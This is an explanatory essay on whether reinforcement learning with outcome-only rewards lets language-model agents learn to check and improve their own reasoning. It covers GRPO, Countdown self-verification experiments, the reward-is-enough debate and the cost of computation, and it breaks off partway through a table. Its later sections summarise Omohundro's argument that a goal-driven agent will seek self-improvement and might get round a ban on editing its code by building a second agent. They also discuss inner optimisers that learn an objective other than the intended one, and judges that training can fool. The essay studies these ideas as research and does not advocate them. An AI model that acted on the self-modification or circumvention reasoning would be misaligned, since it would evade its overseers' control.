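# Can an agent come to improve its own thinking when only results are rewarded?

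## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries something and receives a score, and a training procedure then adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers now use this method to make language models better at mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically. Models trained this way often examine their own work as they write, testing a result, rejecting it and trying another approach. In many of these experiments, the score depended only on the final answer and perhaps its layout, so it did not reward the examining itself. The question is whether an agent can come to improve its own thinking in this way, and if so, how and how far.

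In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with three billion parameters to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing its reasoning between a pair of tags. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the trained model wrote out five attempts. After each of the first four it added "(not 28)". After the fifth, 40 × 14 / 20, it added "(this works)" and gave that as its answer. Neither reward required these remarks, but they reflected actual checking. The checking stopped working when Lee and colleagues switched off as few as three of the network's 576 attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another.

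The first line of the same example gives 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6. The model correctly found that its result differed from the target, then moved on without correcting the subtraction. So the example shows a habit of checking whether an attempt hit the target, but not a habit of checking arithmetic.

### Learning by trial and error

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action. In a language model, the policy is the network itself, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the state is the question and everything the model has written so far. A trajectory is a whole run of states and actions, and the return is the reward the agent collects along it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the agent's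 average return.

Under an outcome reward, every step before the last receives zero, and the last step receives an amount that depends on the result, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward instead goes to each reasoning step that a judge approves. An outcome reward takes less work to produce and is harder to dispute, but it doesn't show which of several hundred steps deserved the credit or blame. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

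One widely used procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), deals with the problem crudely. It has the model write several answers to the same question and scores each against the average of the group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training pushes up the probability of every token in the right answer, giving an idle remark the same weight as the decisive step. Over thousands of questions, the effects on idle remarks should roughly cancel out, since such remarks turn up in wrong answers too. A check that leads to right answers more often should become more common. If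 all four answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the group gives no signal. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) stresses this limitation.

Reinforcement learning rarely starts from an untrained network. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers usually then fine-tune the base model on worked examples, which are questions paired with good answers. Zero-RL skips this stage and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that made the method famous. Lee and colleagues used the same method. The "zero" refers to the number of worked examples added after pretraining. The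 base model has still been exposed to reasoning, because its training text includes a great deal of mathematics in which people check their calculations.

### Four things that share a name

*Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) notes that researchers have used "self-evolution" for many different concepts. "Self-improvement" is used just as loosely. The two terms cover at least four different achievements, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

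In the most modest sense, an agent improves its thinking by thinking longer. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, asked eleven language models to add five four-digit numbers, once directly and once with the partial sums already written out. They call intermediate steps like these thought actions, because they change only the agent's internal state. Accuracy rose in every model, for example from 5 to 96 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0 to 49 per cent in Llama-2-7b. But Hanna and Corrado supplied the partial sums themselves, which left the models only one addition to do. The intermediate steps improved the answers even though no model had to examine its own thinking.

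Reflection here means steps in which an agent examines its own earlier reasoning, whether or not anything improves. Self-correction is reflection that replaces a wrong step or answer with a right one, without outside help. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates the ability to produce candidate answers from the ability to decide whether to accept or revise them, and examines how a single reward for results could train both. An agent may be strong in one and weak in the other. For example, it may produce good answers and then wrongly reject them.

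An agent can also learn from earlier attempts while its weights stay fixed. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes systems that write critiques of their own performance, store them in memory and consult them when choosing what to do next. In *EvoTest* (2025), an agent repeats the same task, and after each attempt a separate component reads the full transcript and rewrites the agent's instructions, memory, settings and routines for using tools. It is less clear whether this agent has improved *itself*, because the designers added the separate component to do the analysis.

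In the most demanding sense, an agent improves its own thinking when its own analysis produces a lasting change in how it thinks, and that change carries over to later problems. The obvious way to do this is to change the agent's weights. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection* does this by training language-model agents on explanations they wrote, after an attempt, of what had happened in it. An agent would also qualify if it kept notes and used them well on unfamiliar problems, or if it rewrote its own code to similar effect. An agent does not qualify if the benefit ends with the problem that prompted the change.

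### Who does the improving

Suppose a model reasons better after a week of reinforcement learning. The optimiser, the part of the training software that changes the weights, may have produced all of the improvement by strengthening whatever came before right answers. The model would then have contributed only its attempts. In the same way, a breeder can produce faster dogs by breeding from the fastest ones, without any of the dogs thinking about how they run.

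Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, make this kind of distinction among existing systems. Their clearest example of improvement from outside is STaR, a 2022 method in which a model attempts problems and researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that reached the right answer. The model does not assess its own strengths, choose what to practise or monitor its progress; the designers settled all of this in advance. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, does more itself. It keeps a library of skills written as small programs and chooses new tasks based on what it can already do. But its procedure for acquiring skills never changes, and it does not reflect on that procedure.

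Any such line faces the objection that if people programmed the agent to reflect, the reflection may not be its own. Liu and van der Schaar reply that every agent originates with people, and that what matters is who makes the decisions during learning. This reply is workable, but it makes the agent's ownership of its reflection a matter of degree. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a mixed case. Its agent attempts a task, receives feedback from the environment, writes a reflection and tries again using that reflection. The optimiser then consolidates the improvement through training. The agent supplies the content of the reflection, but engineers decided that it would reflect at all.

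Only improvement that works through the agent's own analysis should be called self-improvement, though outside optimisation can still bring it about. In the Countdown case, the optimiser trained the model to mark every attempt as right or wrong. The model then uses its own judgement of each attempt to decide whether to keep searching. The optimiser produced this habit, which in turn leads to some of the right answers. People who say "the model taught itself to reason" usually conflate these two steps.

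### What "spontaneous" rules out

Researchers often say that self-analysis arises by itself. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, for example, states that the abilities to verify, detect errors and revise "emerge spontaneously" in language models after reinforcement learning. The word "spontaneously" is useful if it specifically excludes a reward for self-analysis, meaning any reward for examining, judging or revising one's own reasoning in addition to the reward for the result.

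*Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) falls outside the question because it adds to the reward for success a bonus for calibrated reflection, meaning self-assessments that match how the attempt went. So does *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), which trains models to judge their own solutions. Both approaches are sensible and may work better than leaving improvement to chance, but they don't test whether thinking improves when only results are rewarded. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) found more words such as "wait", "however" and "recheck" in the output of models trained on self-verification than in that of zero-RL models. This is to be expected when models are rewarded for checking.

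Under this definition, some process rewards count as rewarding self-analysis. Rewarding correct arithmetic at each line does not count, but also rewarding a line that correctly identifies an earlier mistake does, even if nobody describes the scheme that way.

The definition still allows several other influences, which a stricter reader might also want to exclude. Excluding them can change the conclusion about a given experiment.

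Human examples in the training data are the largest of these. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models of similar size the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30. Before this training, Qwen already checked its work and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues then briefly trained Llama on examples of these habits written by another language model, and it caught up with Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong final answers worked as well as examples with right ones, while placeholder text of the same length did not help. The reward was the same throughout, so the outcome depended on the text the model had been trained on beforehand. If "spontaneous" also means "without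 examples to copy", then no ordinary language model qualifies, and the evidence has to come from networks that were never trained on human reasoning.

Format rewards matter less, but they can unintentionally change how much a model visibly reflects. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that strict format rewards limit exploration, especially in models that follow instructions poorly, and often lead to overthinking. The Countdown model of Lee and colleagues had a format reward, so a reader who allows only rewards for the answer has to exclude it. That reader can use the *SimpleRL-Zoo* results instead. The reward there was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one and nothing for format, and checking still increased in several of the ten base models.

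Training can make a model's answers longer even when no one rewards length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO divides the push each answer receives by the number of tokens in it. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.0058 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less per token, and the model drifts towards writing more when it is wrong. Anyone who treats longer answers as a sign of more careful thought will mistake this drift for progress. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, along with a second distortion, wrong answers no longer kept getting longer.

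The Countdown model was also instructed to think. Its prompt stated that the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process" before it answers, so the model did not start thinking aloud unprompted. Such wording can greatly affect performance. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning and found that it averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks when given the bare question, but 0.0 per cent with a template that told it to reason first inside tags. If reinforcement learning starts from such a mismatch, much of the improvement may be recovery of abilities the template suppressed, though it looks like the model has discovered something new. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains models under prompts that call for reasoning, planning, writing code, recalling knowledge or giving examples, then looks for each of these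 behaviours in the output. If instructions to think disqualify a case, the Countdown model fails again, this time because of its prompt rather than its reward.

It seems best to keep the narrow definition and report the other influences case by case. Excluding every experiment with such influences would leave very few language model experiments to discuss, and would hide how much the influences differ in strength.

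### Three tests

Any claim that an agent has come to improve its own thinking raises three questions. Was the behaviour absent before training? Does it improve the agent's reasoning? Does the improvement last?

The test of absence depends heavily on how a behaviour is measured. Counting words like "wait" is easy, but Zeng and colleagues found that such words track real checking only weakly, so they had a language model classify the responses instead. By that measure, verification and backtracking in Mistral-Small-24B rose from nearly 0 to about 50 per cent of responses during zero-RL, while Qwen-2.5-7B and 32B showed these habits from the outset and hardly changed. Whether the same recipe passes the test therefore depends on the base model. Even "nearly 0" does not establish absence, since a behaviour that appears once in a thousand samples is rare rather than missing, and reinforcement learning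 can multiply rare behaviour. The result is fairly clear for the Countdown model, because Lee and colleagues found components in its base model similar to those that later did its checking.

A new behaviour can be useless, so its effect on reasoning needs a separate test. Longer output is weak evidence of better reasoning. When Zeng and colleagues examined the fluctuating output lengths of one smaller model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. More frequent reflection is also weaker evidence than one would hope, since Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model but that its responses with reflection are not necessarily more accurate than those without. This comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, because a model may reflect most on the problems that are hardest for it. Better evidence comes from counting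 how many answers change from wrong to right after a check and how many from right to wrong, or from disabling the check and measuring any loss in accuracy.

A model's skill at checking may not improve along with its skill at answering. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that as models get better at producing answers, they also get better at judging a bare final answer, but their ability to judge a full chain of reasoning can decline. A model may also stop writing reflective phrases while still checking its work, in which case a count of those phrases would show a loss. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen, late in its training on Countdown, stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the right one.

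The hardest thing to establish is whether the improvement lasts, and it is easy to assume that it does. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) separates adaptation within a task from adaptation that an agent consolidates and transfers to future tasks. The Countdown model clearly shows some adaptation within a task. Its habit of checking also persists from puzzle to puzzle, but the optimiser put that habit in the weights. The model does not retain what it finds out by checking. It may discover four times in one puzzle that addition and subtraction don't work, and still begin the next puzzle exactly as it began that one.

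To pass this test, a model might note after twenty puzzles that it wastes attempts on sums that fall far from the target, conclude that it should try multiplication earlier, and then do so, including in new kinds of puzzle. But further reinforcement learning could produce the same change without this analysis, by favouring trajectories that happened to start with multiplication. The scores would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires removing the analysis or replacing it with a false one, then checking whether the model handles later puzzles differently.

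## The view that no special reward is needed

One answer is that self-analysis needs no reward of its own, because better thinking leads to better results, which are already rewarded. Two separate arguments support this answer. The argument from reward is that training strengthens whatever thinking came before success, so if checking its work helps an agent succeed, the agent will check more often. This could happen even if the agent understands nothing about itself. The instrumental argument is that an agent with goals will see that better thinking would help it reach them, and will start improving its thinking unprompted. This requires an agent that understands a good deal about itself.

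### The argument from reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. Their example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed in a real forest, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals about them. Nobody needs to reward memory separately. They say the environment "demands" it, meaning that a squirrel without memory would go hungrier.

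Silver and colleagues also conjecture that, in a rich enough environment, powerful agents that learn by trial and error will in practice acquire such abilities. The same argument can be applied to self-analysis.

1. The agent keeps adjusting its behaviour so as to collect more reward.
2. In a rich environment, success repeatedly calls for abilities that nobody rewards separately.
3. An agent that keeps adjusting in this way will eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly calls for.
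4. Some environments repeatedly call for examining and revising one's own reasoning.
5. In those environments, therefore, the agent will come to examine and revise its own reasoning, with no reward for doing so.

Silver and colleagues defend the first three premises. The fourth extends their argument, since they discuss abilities such as perception, language and imitation at length but only invite the reader to treat reasoning in the same way. Their discussion of learning comes closest to the fourth premise. An early human might be born in the Arctic or in Africa and face polar bears or lions, locusts or war. No brain could hold the knowledge needed for every such life, so the human has to learn during life. The same seems true of methods of thinking. An agent that faces more kinds of problem than its ready-made methods can handle will do better if it can notice that a method is failing and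 change it.

Supporters of this view mainly cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It still found new opening sequences in Go and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody rewarded either. This shows that rewarding results can produce unrewarded abilities, but it is weaker evidence that doing so can improve an agent's thinking. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) observes that the best programs for these games contained a search procedure that their designers had written by hand. AlphaZero learned which moves to examine and how to judge the resulting positions, but it did not have to discover that looking ahead is useful.

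On this view, the choice of reward matters little. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might need to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Self-analysis could likewise develop under any reward, not just one for correct answers, as long as errors in reasoning reduce the reward and the agent has a chance to catch them.

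But thinking takes time. Silver and colleagues stress that the environment keeps changing while the agent deliberates, so a lion may attack while its prey is still deciding whether to run. Self-analysis is therefore useful only in environments where it helps the agent more than the lost time harms it.

### When a thought is worth having

The statistician I. J. Good was an early source of the idea that a rational agent should weigh the cost of its own thinking. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason. A thought changes nothing outside the agent, so its benefit has to come through a better decision:

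value of a computation = expected value of the decision made after it − expected value of the decision made without it − cost of the computation

Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, says that computing is pointless when the time it takes outweighs the improvement, or when it can't change the choice, as when a chess player studies a position with only one legal move.

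Suppose that an agent's first answers are right 60 per cent of the time. It checks each answer, flags the ones that look wrong, and redoes those with the same 60 per cent chance of success. One version of the check flags half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. Another flags 30 per cent of both. Over 100 questions, the expected results are:

| | Check that discriminates | Check that does not |
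|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 20 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Right answers flagged | 6 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Right answers kept | 54 | 42 |
| Right answers from second attempts | 15.6 | 18 |
| Right answers in total | 69.6 | 60 |

The check that discriminates raises accuracy from 60 to 69.6 per cent. The other check makes the agent redo more answers and gains nothing, because it throws away as many right answers as the second attempts recover. In general, if *p* is the accuracy of each attempt, *a* the share of wrong answers flagged and *b* the share of right answers flagged, then:

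gain in accuracy = p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

In the example, the gain is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 9.6 percentage points. How often the agent flags its answers does not in itself affect the gain, so a check that flags 90 per cent of both right and wrong answers gains nothing. The gain is greatest when the agent's first answers are right half the time, and it shrinks as their accuracy approaches 0 or 100 per cent. When first answers are right 95 per cent of the time, the check in the example adds only 1.9 points. Training that improves an agent's first answers therefore also weakens the pressure to check them.

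The effect of an outcome reward is clearest when the agent has written its first answer and can either flag it or keep it. If the answer is wrong, flagging it raises the chance of success from 0 to 60 per cent. If the answer is right, flagging it lowers the chance from 100 to 60 per cent. Training therefore pushes the agent to flag wrong answers and keep right ones, provided that something in the network differs between the two cases. If nothing does, the pressures cancel exactly, because flagging gains 60 points in the 40 per cent of cases where the answer is wrong and loses 40 points in the 60 per cent where it is right. Outcome reward thus favours only checks that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though checking itself earns no reward, and this is the best support for the fourth premise.

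The assumption about second attempts is generous, because questions that an agent gets wrong tend to be harder than the ones it gets right. Suppose a second attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 80 per cent of the time after a right one, which still averages 60 per cent over all questions. The discriminating check then raises accuracy only to 64.8 per cent, a gain half as large as the original.

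A check can also reduce accuracy. If the agent flags and redoes half of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones, accuracy falls to 50.4 per cent. In formal models, the value of information is never negative, a standard result that Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will*, but this assumes that the agent makes the best possible decision with the information. More self-analysis therefore helps only if the agent also knows how far to trust it. An agent that knew how bad its check was could keep the flagged answers and redo the rest, which would raise accuracy to 69.6 per cent.

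So far checking has carried no penalty. If a right answer adds 1 to the reward, each check subtracts 0.02 and each second attempt subtracts 0.1, then checking subtracts an average of 0.046 per question (0.02 plus 26 per cent of 0.1). The discriminating check still yields a net gain of 0.05, while the useless one now lowers the reward. But many outcome rewards don't penalize thinking. The useless check then leaves the average reward unchanged, so training has no steady tendency to remove it, and useless reflection can persist alongside reflection that works.

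Setting a fixed trade-off between correctness and time means combining them in a single number. *Reward is enough* allows for this, since one number can express a weighted combination of aims. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) denies that a single number can account for every aspect of intelligence and argues for rewards with several explicit objectives. The dispute matters less here than in general, because the calculation above needs only two aims and a fixed trade-off between them.

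### Useful does not mean found

These calculations show that a good check is worth making, but not that an agent will discover one by trial and error. The third premise covers that discovery step, and most critics of the argument attack that premise.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) argues that the reward-is-enough thesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that Silver and colleagues offer no specific evidence and only repeat that the observed solutions are consistent with reward maximisation. The objection has some merit, because the thesis can explain almost any behaviour. If a squirrel remembers where its nuts are, memory must have raised its reward, and if it forgets, the effort of remembering must have outweighed the benefit. The objection is weaker when the thesis is applied to checking, because an experiment could disprove the prediction that training will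 strengthen checks that separate right answers from wrong ones and will not consistently strengthen checks that don't.

A harder problem is what Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, mostly ones that improve performance straight away. It may therefore never reach an excellent method that helps only when complete, because partial versions bring no improvement. Self-correction has at least two parts, noticing that an answer is wrong and then trying again. Neither part improves results alone, since an agent that notices errors but never tries again stays at 60 per cent, as does one that tries again at random.

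The difficulty largely disappears once an agent sometimes tries again after flagging an answer. Under the example's assumptions, each percentage point of difference between *a* and *b* then adds 0.24 points of accuracy, so training can improve the check gradually. This initial obstacle would explain why the Llama model that Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown fell so far behind Qwen until they showed it examples of checking and backtracking.

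Silver and colleagues concede part of this. They offer no guarantee of how much experience an agent will need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They add that an agent can use more than the reward itself. For example, it can learn to predict its future reward, and then learn from changes in that prediction long before the task ends. This helps with credit assignment, but the third premise still depends heavily on the word "eventually", because we can infer little about what a particular model will learn in a week from what a good enough learner would learn with enough experience.

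Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, doubts that one reward can train every part of a mind. His first example is a young bird learning to sing. The circuit that controls the song should get more reward the better the song sounds. But the bird also has to decide how long to practise, and it needs practice most when it sings badly. If the only reward is for sounding good, the worst singers will find practice least rewarding. According to Byrnes, birds evolved to avoid this problem by sending different signals to different parts of the brain.

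Self-analysis within a single problem avoids this conflict, even though an agent needs it most when its reasoning is poor. The agent earns its reward after it has corrected its answer, so the effort and the benefit fall in the same trajectory. The conflict returns when the benefit comes later. Suppose an agent finishes a puzzle and then works out why it wasted four attempts. As with the bird's practice, this analysis earns nothing if each puzzle has its own reward, because it helps only with later puzzles. An outcome reward for single problems therefore supports self-correction much better than lasting self-improvement. Designers can change this by basing the reward on a whole series of problems, which is also how some learned learning procedures arise.

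Byrnes's second example, about wishful thinking, is an imaginary man called Ned whose brain responds to every bad event by weakening whatever led up to it. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. His brain then makes him less keen on camping, but also less likely to open his eyes at such a sound or to recognise a spider. Byrnes argues that real brains avoid this because the main reward signal does not train much of perception. By analogy, an agent that trains its judgement and its answers with the same reward might learn not to see its own mistakes.

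Whether this happens depends on whether denying an error can raise the reward. When answers are checked against a fixed key, a wrong answer scores zero whatever the agent believes about it, and acknowledging the error gives the agent a second chance. A judge who can be fooled might score a confident answer with no admitted mistakes above one that shows its corrections, and training would then favour the appearance of sound reasoning. The argument from reward is therefore most convincing for tasks such as mathematics, where an agent can't get a wrong answer accepted by sounding confident.

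Byrnes also finds the thesis ambiguous. If evolution counts as a process that maximises reward, the thesis is trivially true, since evolution produced human intelligence. If the thesis concerns learning within one lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false, because brains also rely on predictive learning, circuits fixed by the genes and several auxiliary signals. He expects the reply that a system with such parts is still a reinforcement learner, just a more sophisticated one. *Reward is enough* partly supports that reply, since it allows agents to use predictions and other signals from experience. But the reply makes the thesis weaker than the paper's title suggests. A language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text before it receives any reward, so even if it later learns to check its work without being rewarded for checking, reward was not the only thing that taught it.

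Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward "chisels" patterns of thinking into the network. Rewarding a robot for picking up litter strengthens whatever routines it used to recognise litter, look for it and put it away. The robot may then seek litter and have no particular interest in reward. Turner is objecting to how people tend to think of reward, as a measure of how good an outcome is that a well-trained agent will want.

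Turner's account is compatible with the argument from reward, and in one way it is the clearest statement of the mechanism. But it implies that an agent trained by reward may not seek better thinking, even if better thinking would bring more reward. Reward can strengthen only computations that took place, so it cannot strengthen a check the agent has never made. Silver and colleagues can accept this, because their premises concern what training does to behaviour rather than what the agent wants. Turner's account describes GRPO well, because the optimiser adjusts the weights after the answer is finished. It fits less well for an agent that predicts future reward and plans by those predictions, since such an agent could come to treat reward as a goal.

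### The instrumental argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the instrumental argument its best-known form. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that a system with goals will have one drive to understand how it works and another to make itself better. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. He set out the reasoning step by step in a short talk on the paper, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, published as a transcript. It comes to this:

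1. The agent has a goal and takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. Its possible actions include changing its own software or hardware.
3. A better algorithm or a faster way of learning would improve its performance from then on.
4. The agent can foresee this.
5. So it will try to improve itself, unless the costs or risks are too high.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. An ordinary action helps once, while an improvement in thinking helps with everything that comes after it. Suppose that an agent can spend ten hours making itself 1 per cent more efficient. It recovers those ten hours after 1,000 hours of work and saves time from then on. An agent that expects to work for years therefore has a strong reason to make the change, while one whose task ends this afternoon has none. The agent's goal hardly matters, and Omohundro's example is a robot that cares only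 about chess.

A careless change might subtly alter the agent's goals and make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its future. The agent therefore has reason to analyze and understand itself in detail before it changes anything. This would count as self-improvement in the most demanding sense, because the agent's own analysis directs the change and the change lasts. Omohundro also doubts that designers could easily prevent such self-improvement. An agent barred from editing its own code might build a second agent to do the improved computations, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one.

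He also argues that such an agent will want to remove every irrationality in itself. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste resources driving in circles, and others can exploit such preferences for money. Competition corrects only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas an agent that examines itself can look for all of them. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them.

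Bostrom's version of the argument is weaker and easier to defend. Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, so he expects many kinds of agent to adopt cognitive enhancement as an instrumental goal, one they pursue for the sake of another. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, but they file them because doing so serves their other goals.

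Bostrom also gives reasons why an agent might prefer to stay as it is. Intelligence and knowledge take time, effort and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. These reasons apply the value of computation to a whole mind instead of a single thought. Bostrom limits his claim that a rational agent would value enhancement very highly to the case where its goals are more or less unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else.

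### What the agent must already have

The instrumental argument assumes a lot about the agent. The agent must have a goal that extends beyond the current task, know enough about its own thinking to see what is wrong with it, and have some way to make a lasting change.

None of these follows from training on results. A model that learns to answer one question at a time may have no aim beyond the current answer, and Turner's objection means we can't simply assume that it wants reward. Self-knowledge can't be assumed either. The Countdown model of Lee and colleagues, for example, overlooked its own faulty subtraction, and an agent can't plan to fix a fault it doesn't notice. A model may also lack the means to improve. If it has fixed weights and no memory, it might reach a correct conclusion about its bad habits and lose it when the text ends.

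Omohundro could reply that he means sufficiently powerful systems, which would have all three. That would protect the argument, but it would then explain only what capable agents will do with abilities they already have, not how a weaker agent would come to examine its thinking at all. A better reply is that an agent can meet the requirements to different degrees. An agent with a long task has a reason to save time later in that task. It may know only that one kind of attempt keeps failing, and it may be able to change how it works only by writing notes to a file. That would be enough for a modest version of the argument, in which the agent writes down a better method and reuses it.

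Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, questions whether capable agents would have any incentive to improve themselves. Salib holds that the incentives are more complicated than the classic arguments suggest, which assume that such agents will naturally try to improve. Omohundro's own warning about altered goals shows one way this could be so. Suppose a change would make an agent 10 per cent better at achieving its goal, but might replace the goal with one worthless to it. The change is worth making only if the risk is below about 9 per cent, since 1.1 × 0.91 is roughly 1. An agent that can't estimate the risk may do better not to change itself.

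This consideration is a strong reason not to rewrite one's own weights or code, but hardly a reason not to redo a calculation. An agent could therefore have good reason to check its answers and keep notes on its methods, yet still decline to make the deeper changes Omohundro has in mind.

### Where the goals might come from

Hubinger and colleagues offer a possible link between the two arguments. They ask when training would produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which they define as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer; "inner optimiser" is a plainer name. A system can produce good results without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, because its designer already did.

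They expect inner optimisers mainly where an agent faces very varied situations. Noughts and crosses needs only a few fixed rules, so training has no need to produce a search. In chess, no list of rules covers every position, and it pays to work out a move on the spot. They illustrate this with a simple model. Let *P* be the total effort that goes into training, *N* the number of situations that each need a different policy, and *x* the effort the agent puts into searching when it meets one of them. Let *f(x)* be the training effort it takes to produce an agent capable of that much search. Then:

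effort applied to each situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

The first term is preparation, which training has to spread over all *N* situations. The second is thinking on the spot, which the agent can devote entirely to the situation in front of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *P* is 10,000 and *f(x)* is *x*². With 10 situations, the best value of *x* is 5, which adds almost nothing to the roughly 1,000 units of preparation for each. With 100 situations, the best value is 50, and search provides 50 of the 125 units applied to each. With 1,000 situations, it is best to use all the training to improve the ability to search. The agent then applies 100 units to each situation, compared with 10 if it relied on preparation alone.

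Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Like the argument from reward, it shows which agent would do best but not which one training will find. They also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than every turn in one long maze. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes this argument from compression. One reason for doubt is that a search is short to describe only if the same instructions can run many times. In a network without loops, each round of the search may need its own set of weights, which would eliminate the saving.

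An agent that can store intermediate results has longer to finish its computation. Hubinger and colleagues expect this kind of memory to favour inner optimisers, and they expect a penalty on computing time to discourage them. A language model that reasons in writing has such memory, since it can read back every step it has written. Writing out steps also lets it compute in a loop, because each new token passes through the same weights.

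Even if training produces an inner optimiser, its objective may differ from the reward. In one of their examples, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. It may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody could tell which during training. The instrumental argument would apply in either case, but an agent that looked for red things would improve its thinking about red things. How useful its self-improvement was to anyone else would depend on which objective it had learned.

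An inner optimiser also need not examine its own thinking. A chess search, for example, compares moves but not ways of searching. To examine its own thinking, an agent would have to include its own methods among the things it can choose between, which is the second premise of Omohundro's argument. The Countdown model's search for a combination that hits the target comes close to the definition of an inner optimiser, but the alternatives it compares are all sums. To improve its method, it would also have to compare different ways of searching for them.

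## The view that training can only select thinking the agent can already do

The argument from reward does not explain where a useful thought comes from. If reward strengthens only computations that took place, as Turner holds, the agent must already be capable of a thought before reward can strengthen it. On this view, training changes when and how often an agent thinks in a certain way, but does not create that way of thinking.

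Hanna and Corrado give this view a mathematical form. They ask when model-free reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour directly from reward and does not plan with a model of the world, will lead an agent to think. It is surprising that an agent trained this way ever thinks, because a thought brings no reward, changes nothing outside the agent and takes time. They conclude that an agent that had finished learning would never think. An agent that is still learning may think, but only if its policy already contains better behaviour that a thought can trigger.

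### A world with thoughts in it

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it follows its policy from there.

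A thought MDP adds a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. At each step the agent takes one action of either kind:

| | Environment action | Thought action |
|---|---|---|
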